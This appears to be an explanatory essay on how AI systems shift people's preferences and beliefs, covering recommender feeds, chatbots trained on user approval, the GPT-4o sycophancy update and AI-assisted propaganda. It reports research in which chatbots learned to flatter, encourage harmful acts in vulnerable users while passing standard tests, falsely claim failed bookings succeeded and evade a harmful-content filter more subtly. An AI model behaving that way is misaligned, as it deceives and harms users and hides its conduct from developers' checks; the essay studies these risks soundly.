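In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that designers predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it, using a model trained on users' past choices. Designers would then compare these predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to cause much trouble. A safe shift could be no change at all, or the change that would happen if users saw items chosen at random, which Carroll and colleagues call a natural shift.

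Researchers tested the idea on simulated users who were more predictable, and so easier to engage, when they had certain tastes. The table shows how much engagement the users' chosen items would produce, judged by three sets of tastes. The last column shows the results for a system that loses points when it moves users away from the safe shifts.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Short-sighted system | Long-term system | Long-term system with penalty |
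|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its items were worth about nothing when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted system also shifted people's tastes, though less. The penalty worked, but it cut the long-term system's engagement by 30%, so a company that cares only about engagement has a reason not to use it. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that would reward shifting tastes, and note that this won't be true of every real system.

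A common objection is that people often welcome changes in their tastes. Someone may be glad that a music service got her into jazz, but under a penalty on any departure from her original tastes, this would be treated as a harm. Carroll and colleagues accept that their definition of safe shifts excludes some good changes, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed. A random feed is also a strange standard for what is natural, since hardly anyone chooses what to read at random.

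Ashton and Franklin (2022) reply in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that designers need to know people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and so would benefit from a recipe service that brought this about. But the user in the two-step example may click on half the outraged posts she sees and wish she didn't. A recommender can't learn this from her clicks, so Ashton and Franklin suggest that it ask for consent before changing someone's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance.

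They acknowledge that a recommender could get around this by changing the meta-preferences too. These are more stable than ordinary preferences, but after months of outrage the user might say she is glad to know how bad things are. Asking her beforehand avoids that problem, but she then has to judge tastes she has never had.

### Training chatbots on simulated approval

Chatbots can also learn from people's reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The chatbot already had ordinary safety training and behaved well in most settings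 at first. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behaviour in all four:

- **Therapy:** Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of making it.
- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
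- **Politics:** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinions were.

Only part of this involves changing the user. In the therapy and politics settings, each conversation ended after one reply, so the chatbot could earn reward only by saying what people already wanted to hear. The advice setting is closer to the two-step example. Simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then tended to give better ratings, so training rewarded the chatbot for getting them to take it. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

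Not everyone in therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only some users who would. They gave these users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. A developer who read 50 random conversations would expect to find only one with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

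The safety measures partly failed. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to avoid bad ratings in a way that was harder to detect. It discouraged people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

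In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when models compete for an audience. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model played 20 audience members who chose between pairs of messages, and training made the winning messages more likely. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement for Qwen came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though they had instructed it to stick to the facts.

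The trained model won about 57.5% of its contests with the untrained one, 7.5 percentage points more than expected if they were equally good. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. In one example, a news article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80.

These figures come from one model and one training method. The same method reduced disinformation in Llama's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by facts such as age and income instead of by biography, disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 77.4%. Populist language in campaign statements increased more consistently, which suggests that the side effects depend on what the audience likes as well as on competition.

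### Evidence from real people

Both experiments used simulated users, and real people might notice an invented fact or object to bad advice. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests that training on a simulated audience can produce text that appeals to real people. It is weak evidence that making text more appealing makes it less honest, because the share of pitches with misleading claims in this task rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, which could be noise.

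Users of Meta's chatbot can respond to a message with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used these reactions to build a reward model that predicts which replies will get a heart. They then trained a language model on that score along with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

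That version of the chatbot was more cheerful and sometimes ended conversations for no apparent reason, with messages such as "bye, sending love!" Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so saying goodbye became a way to earn one. This is an example of Goodhart's law with real users, but it doesn't show that the chatbot changed them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides better evidence that a chatbot can change people while winning their approval. It reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Flattering chatbots made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings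 would reward both the flattery and its effects.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar risks in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. A program checked whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-ups than average.

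These are mostly risks of harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. But in about 50 conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and most expressed no regret. Ratings are unlikely to reveal this harm, because the people affected don't think anything has gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

The closest real example of the whole mechanism is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next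 day.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company can't say how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on user approval. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, and most of the automated tests looked good, but none of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

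This shows that training on approval can contribute to flattery in a widely used product, but not that GPT-4o learned to change people so that they would give better ratings later. Agreeing with users could raise the model's score immediately, as in the therapy setting.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with advice that people like at first and regret a week later. But the two-step example suggests that a system that plans for long-term satisfaction has more to gain from making people easier to satisfy. A developer can reduce this risk by using long-term ratings to check a model without training on them, although repeatedly choosing the version with the best ratings would bring back some of the incentive.

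### When the operator knows

This form of AI manipulation fits the narrow sense of "unaligned" better than the others. A chatbot secretly instructed to promote a policy does what its operator wants. But if Mark wants people to find posts they enjoy, a model that gets clicks by making them angrier does what its training rewarded, not what he intended. GPT-4o's flattery is a fairly clear case because OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged it.

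The same model becomes a tool of misuse if Mark wants the change in his users rather than just accepting the harm. Suppose he knows that the two-step model gains its extra 0.15 clicks by making people respond to outrage, and he chooses it to get those clicks. The model is then doing what he intends, because changing his users is his means of getting the clicks rather than a side effect.

An operator may prefer not to find out how its feed affects people. Carroll and colleagues recommend that designers predict preference shifts before deployment. If regulators required companies to do this, an operator could no longer plausibly claim to be unaware that its feed might change users' preferences.

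## What ranked social media feeds do to political views

A social media feed can order posts by time or by how people are likely to react to them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A ranked feed uses a recommender system, which can also add posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction to each post, including reposting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

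A simple system of this kind multiplies the chance of each reaction by a weight that the company has chosen, then adds up the results:

Score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a ranked feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. She has a 1% chance of liking a post by a politician she can't stand, but a 3% chance of sending an angry reply. That post scores 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.31 and appears above the photo. A chronological feed would show the politician's post only if she followed him or someone she follows had shared it.

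Critics claim that ranking posts for engagement changes people's political views. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and compare their views afterwards. Comparing people who already have different feeds can't test the claim, because someone whose feed is full of angry posts may have chosen to follow angry accounts.

### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023). But the change had no detectable effect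 on users' political knowledge, their polarisation on issues or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It found no measurable effect on attitudes either.

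These experiments are good evidence that changing a Facebook feed for three months doesn't change people's politics much, but weaker evidence that ranking has no effect. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which may have influenced what those friends shared. Meta, which owns Facebook, also introduced 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment, so the comparison group wasn't using the ordinary version. Meta helped to design the studies too. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but wrote that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

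The participants had already been using ranked feeds. If ranking had changed their views years earlier, three months without it might not have changed them back.

### Turning it on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested how switching to or from a ranked feed affects users of X, formerly Twitter. They ran the experiment without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed, the default, and a chronological one. The researchers asked US users which they had been using, then randomly assigned them to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed before the study and about 3,760 the ranked one.

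| Result after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of people's policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Don't have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
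| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning on the ranked feed moved people's views to the right. The share of priorities that Republicans favour, such as immigration and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points. Views shifted by 5.5 points on the Trump investigations and 7.4 points on Zelensky. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th.

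Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Views changed by one point or less on each of these three questions, and none of the changes is clearly different from zero. The group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other, so the lack of a clear effect isn't due to too few participants.

Neither switch detectably changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with. The shift in views seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

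### Why turning it off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. A ranked feed shows users new accounts, and some users follow them. If those users later switch to a chronological feed, it will still contain posts from those accounts.

People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, while people who switched away from it didn't noticeably change whom they followed. The researchers also used a browser extension to record what some participants would have seen on a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed for the seven weeks than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. That estimate is rough, because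 only 599 people across the whole experiment ran the extension at the end.

Following an account can also change someone's opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded young Americans for keeping up with progressive video creators. Their policy views moved to the left, so the effect isn't limited to conservative accounts.

The table also fits this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed answered the three opinion questions much like people who had used it all along, as we would expect if the feed changes views fairly quickly and the change then lasts. But people's original feeds were not randomly assigned. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose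 to avoid a ranked feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure. A better test would randomly assign new users to a feed on the day they join, before either feed has affected whom they follow.

If the explanation is right, the 2020 experiments would have found little even if Facebook's ranking had once changed people's views, but this doesn't show that it had. Facebook and X have different users and algorithms, and the 2020 studies didn't test what happens when people start using a ranked feed.

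### Engagement and what people say they want

A company could reply that a ranked feed gives people more of what they like. Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated each post without being told which feed it came from, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

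Overall, people liked the ranked posts very slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological political posts (by 0.18). The ranked political posts contained much more anger. Ranked posts as a whole were also more often hostile towards the other side, and people reported feeling worse about their political opponents after reading them. These were immediate reactions to single posts, so they don't show that anyone's opinion of the other party changed for long.

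The researchers also simulated a third feed of the ten posts each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mainly because it left out posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Asking people what they want could therefore make feeds more pleasant without exposing them to more opposing views. However, the simulation had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so it could include few civil posts by opponents.

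### Changing what the ranking promotes

Researchers can also keep a feed ranked but change the ranking rule. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model looked for political posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, such as posts that supported political violence or opposed working with the other side. The extension changed nothing for three days, then for a week it moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

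On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than people whose feeds stayed the same, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects are only just distinguishable from zero. How long people spent on X and how often they liked or shared posts showed no clear change, which suggests that a company could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement.

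This result is compatible with the finding that X's own ranking left affective polarisation unchanged. Switching to the chronological feed changes many things, including how much news and entertainment users see, whereas the extension targeted the posts most likely to make users dislike their political opponents.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable. Another added articles from reliable news organisations across the political spectrum.

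Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, while in the US it has typically grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. The effects were largest, at just over 0.04 standard deviations, for the alternative that added news and the one that promoted constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage. None of the changes detectably affected support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so changing the feeds on people's phones as well might have had a larger effect.

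Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that making a feed better for society doesn't always hurt business.

### By-product or choice

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and publicly endorsed Trump in July 2024, may have wanted X to move people to the right. The shift could also be a by-product of ranking posts for engagement.

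Some evidence suggests that it was a by-product. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content well before Musk took over. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, also from before the takeover, used automated accounts that behaved without political preference. Accounts that started by following left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre and saw more conservative content, while those that started on the right stayed on the right.

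Compared with the chronological feed, X's 2023 ranked feed raised the share of posts from liberal and conservative activists by about three percentage points each. It cut the share from liberal news outlets by about five points and from conservative ones by about two, partly because there were more liberal news posts to cut. Some of the feed's conservative tilt may therefore come from how X ranked news. X may have ranked news lower because news posts get fewer reactions, or because someone at the company wanted people to see less of the traditional media.

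Angry replies may also contribute. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) describes a study of 715 US users by Ziv Epstein and colleagues. Replies made up only 6.8% of people's interactions with posts, but they seemed to have a large effect on what the algorithm showed them. Democrats in particular replied to posts that conflicted with their values and then saw more of them. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused this. Replies also can't fully explain the shift in 2023, because Democrats' views hardly changed then.

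A fault in X's recommendations is also possible. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reports that X fixed a problem that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts people didn't follow, but nothing shows that it existed in 2023.

The tilt could still be deliberate, since an owner could inherit it and keep it because he likes it, or add to it. X published source code for its algorithm a few months before the experiment, but people can't tell from the code alone what a trained model has learned or why someone chose a particular weight.

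X's engineers could help settle the matter by using internal data to check whether conservative posts rank higher than other posts with the same predicted engagement. If they do, something other than predicted engagement is raising their rank. If they don't, the tilt comes from the predictions or the weights, and records of past changes might show whether anyone chose those weights for political reasons. Researchers without access to this data could look for a sudden jump in conservative content after an update, when users' behaviour hadn't changed.

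If someone at X wanted the shift, the algorithm did what its operator intended, like a chatbot secretly instructed to favour a policy. If the shift was a by-product, X is in the same position as Mark. If X knows about the effect and leaves the ranking unchanged, it accepts that effect.

Neither explanation requires an algorithm optimized to change its users, since a system that optimizes only for immediate engagement can change them as a side effect. These experiments measured how feeds affect people, but not whether an algorithm had learned to change people's preferences to increase later engagement. To test this, researchers would have to check whether the system gives up likely reactions now to get more from the same user later.

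## Propaganda made with AI

A ranked feed can change people's views unintentionally. AI also gives propagandists cheaper ways to try to change them deliberately. If a foreign government wanted voters to believe that a candidate secretly owns a casino, its agents could fake a photograph of her there or invent fifty local residents who are furious about it. If they post the story on enough websites, a chatbot might repeat it to someone who asks about her. A chatbot might also give one of her supporters the wrong election date without any propagandist being involved.

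People often call all of this AI disinformation, but AI makes something different cheaper in each case.

| | What AI makes cheaper |
|---|---|
| False content, such as invented stories, images and recordings | Writing, translating and faking |
| Coordinated false identities | Inventing biographies, writing in many voices and running many accounts |
| Planted falsehoods that chatbots repeat | Reaching people at the moment they ask a question |
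| Honest chatbot errors | Answering questions that people once put to an election office, with no official checking the reply |

### Invented columnists

*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an influence operation based in Iran that used seven fictitious authors. A small Florida newspaper published a column by one of them, the supposed freelance writer Ervin B. Hoskins, that warned Americans about the consequences of war with Iran. Articles under his name also appeared in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor.

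OpenAI exposed the operation in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished since July 2025. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, write to editors offering them, and produce reports for internal use. They also had it write social media comments in bulk, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

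The deception in the Florida column was about who had written it. A real writer could have held the opinion it expressed, so an editor who checked every fact in the column might still have printed it. Some commentators nonetheless describe these articles as fabricated news stories.

OpenAI's report also describes a Russian operation in Latin America. Its operators controlled a research organisation through an invented woman called Mia Clark and recruited local people, who apparently did genuine research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough that officials denied them. OpenAI placed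 the operation in Category 5 of a six-level scale that rates how far propaganda spreads beyond its own accounts, the first operation it had disrupted at that level.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

These cases show what operators used AI for, but not how much it helped. The best evidence on that comes from DC Weekly, a website that looked like an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operation used narrative laundering, spreading false or misleading information while hiding its source. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* gives the example of an invented story that Ukraine's first lady had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery. The story appeared on a Nigerian news site and then spread on social media. DC Weekly's everyday articles helped make such stories look respectable.

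*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word from other outlets. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them, often with a new political slant. The operators sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, one of which described an article's tone as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine".

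After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the new rate with the rate before that drop. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as staffing. The site also began to draw on a wider range of sources, because the model could translate Russian state media and add the desired slant to mainstream reports.

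The researchers then showed 880 US adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI seems to have let the operators publish more without making the articles noticeably worse. The study didn't measure how many people read the site's articles.

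### Changing the subject

A made-up story can be useful to a propagandist even if it persuades nobody. Researchers at Clemson tested this idea on Storm-1516, a campaign publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence (DFRLab, *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states*, 2026). Two of them, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, explain their PNAS paper in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

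The study followed 11 invented stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Each story contained a word that people had rarely used in connection with him, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". Among all posts on X that mentioned Zelensky, the share that also contained the new word was close to zero before a story appeared and averaged about 8% in the following week. The study also tracked the stories through Google searches, which are a sign of curiosity but not of belief.

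Linvill argues that Storm-1516 is trying to change what people talk about, and that this can be as powerful as changing their minds. A politician who sees thousands of posts about Zelensky's yachts may conclude that voters care about corruption in Ukraine, even if most of them have never heard the story. Wack and colleagues note that members of the US Congress repeated the yacht story, but nobody has shown that it changed a vote there.

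The 8% is a share of posts, not readers. A count based on words also includes posts that mocked or debunked a story, though a campaign meant only to set the topic would benefit from those too. The figure measures the whole campaign, which relied heavily on influencers, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

### Deepfakes before the midterms

A deepfake is a realistic fake image or recording of a person made with AI. In early September 2026, a project called Bot Blocker warned about deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urging Americans not to vote for Democrats in the November midterm elections. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Bot Blocker blamed Matryoshka, a Russian network of automated accounts. Two senior Democrats in Congress later cited a classified intelligence report, which outsiders cannot check,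 on Russia's use of AI to spread disinformation about candidates.

Posts from Russian bots on X got up to 200,000 views in their first hour but then stopped gaining views, and they got almost no likes or reposts. Bloomberg found that fake engagement had inflated the view counts, so the real audience was probably much smaller.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, another video, probably made with AI, falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, connected the video to Storm-1516.

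Fakes like these no longer require much skill. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and again in October. Every tool they asked for deceptive election media produced something convincing, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The results included a scene of a person stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box and a fake federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. In a scene of ballot tampering, one tool, Runway, replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back when asked.

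Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise AI-generated media, including media they had made themselves. Their safeguards worked better for text. When the researchers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud, all of them refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure. By October, ChatGPT was answering requests for fake election images with cartoons, which suggests that developers can fix part of the problem.

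### When chatbots repeat the story

The morning after the Talarico video appeared, Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated its false claim, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview even cited pages that didn't mention the matter. A person who saw the video on X might have been suspicious of the account that posted it, but a chatbot's answer doesn't show that account.

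The chatbots were vulnerable because the claim was new. Journalists had not had time to investigate it, so a web search returned little except the falsehood. Researchers call such a gap in reliable information a data void. The propagandists may not have been targeting chatbots, since a story posted for human readers can fill the void just as well.

Two studies seem to disagree about how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five leading models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on questions about stories the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with its version. But GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers.

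Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. GDI, which studies disinformation, asked only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media mostly didn't, such as the supposed Russian capture of a village called Volnoye. It also counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the model added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. Those answers make up about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, which is still well above Greene and Shapiro's figure.

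So the risk is probably low for someone who asks about the war in general, and higher for someone who has just seen an obscure rumour and asks a chatbot to check it. A single answer is also weak evidence of how a model responds to a question. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the model's answers ranged from an unqualified yes to saying there was no evidence.

### Wrong answers about voting

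Chatbots also mislead voters when nobody has planted propaganda. When Brennan Center researchers asked Claude whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, it explained why this was implausible, but it also said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Ahmed calls this a minor mistake, but an error about when or where to vote could matter more.

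Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her polling station closes at nine, when it closes at eight. She could miss her chance to vote, but this isn't manipulation, because nobody was using the answer to influence her. If a campaign had planted the wrong time on websites so that chatbots would repeat it, the campaign would have deceived her. She might have received exactly the same answer in both cases, so nobody can tell from the answer alone whether she was manipulated.

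Unintentional errors can still harm some groups more than others. Greene, Shapiro and their partners at the University of Pennsylvania tested how well models answered questions about who could vote in the 2026 US election, and when, where and how. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. A company that learns this and changes nothing has accepted the harm, even though it never wanted to mislead Spanish speakers.

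### Whether AI makes much difference

Sceptics point out that propagandists never lacked content. DC Weekly copied its articles for free before it adopted AI. During the 2016 US election, a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier for reading phone calls, a model could write 1,000 posts of 300 words for about 40 cents. But this saves money only on writing, and Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that the main challenge is distribution, or getting the content in front of people in a credible way.

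AI-made propaganda often reaches few people. In 2026 OpenAI disrupted a China-linked campaign against data centres in the US and found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own activity. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI is not a neutral party, because it is trying to build such centres. OpenAI also wrote that the Iranian and Russian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". A chatbot can change opinions in a long conversation, but a propagandist first has to get people to talk to it.

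Researchers rarely measure whether propaganda changes votes. A 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues did, and found no meaningful link between seeing the Internet Research Agency's posts on Twitter in 2016 and changes in people's attitudes or votes. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they were mostly strong Republicans, whom the posts were unlikely to sway.

This is a good argument against assuming that large amounts of AI content will swing elections, but AI can also help with distribution. The Iranian operators used it to write to editors, who then published the articles to real audiences. The Talarico story could also reach voters through chatbots. OpenAI knows only about the operations it detects, and more successful ones may use models that run on the operators' own computers.

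Coordinated AI personas could make distribution easier still. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen repeatedly (the illusory truth effect). *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes campaigns that exploit this by posting one message from many accounts. Identical messages are easy to spot, but a model can reword each one so that fifty invented residents seem to have reached the same opinion independently. Operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) created false American and Chinese immigrant identities and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. The data-centre campaign's weak results suggest that more accounts don't guarantee an audience, but its accounts may have been cruder than those now possible.

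AI can also help liars who don't use it. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can claim the recording is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. According to The Decoder, the simplest way to use AI to deceive is to claim that others are using it. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely said that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally.

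In 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues published five experiments that tested the liar's dividend on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true story about a scandal as misinformation kept more support when people had read about the scandal, but the excuse largely failed when people had seen video of it. The excuse may work better against video now that people have seen many convincing AI videos, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

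### Who wanted the falsehood

The Iranian operators and the makers of the Talarico video set out to deceive, and the tools did what they wanted, so both are cases of misuse. A more obedient model would have served them better. Refusing is difficult when the request is only to improve an article's English, since thousands of honest writers ask for the same thing.

Storm-1516 wanted people to believe the false claim about Talarico, but Google and Microsoft presumably wanted their chatbots to give accurate answers, so Gemini and Copilot departed from their operators' intentions when they repeated it. By Shah and colleagues' criterion, this was probably a mistake rather than misalignment, because nothing suggests that the chatbots in any sense knew the claim was false. The same is true of the wrong answers about voting, except that no propagandist was involved.

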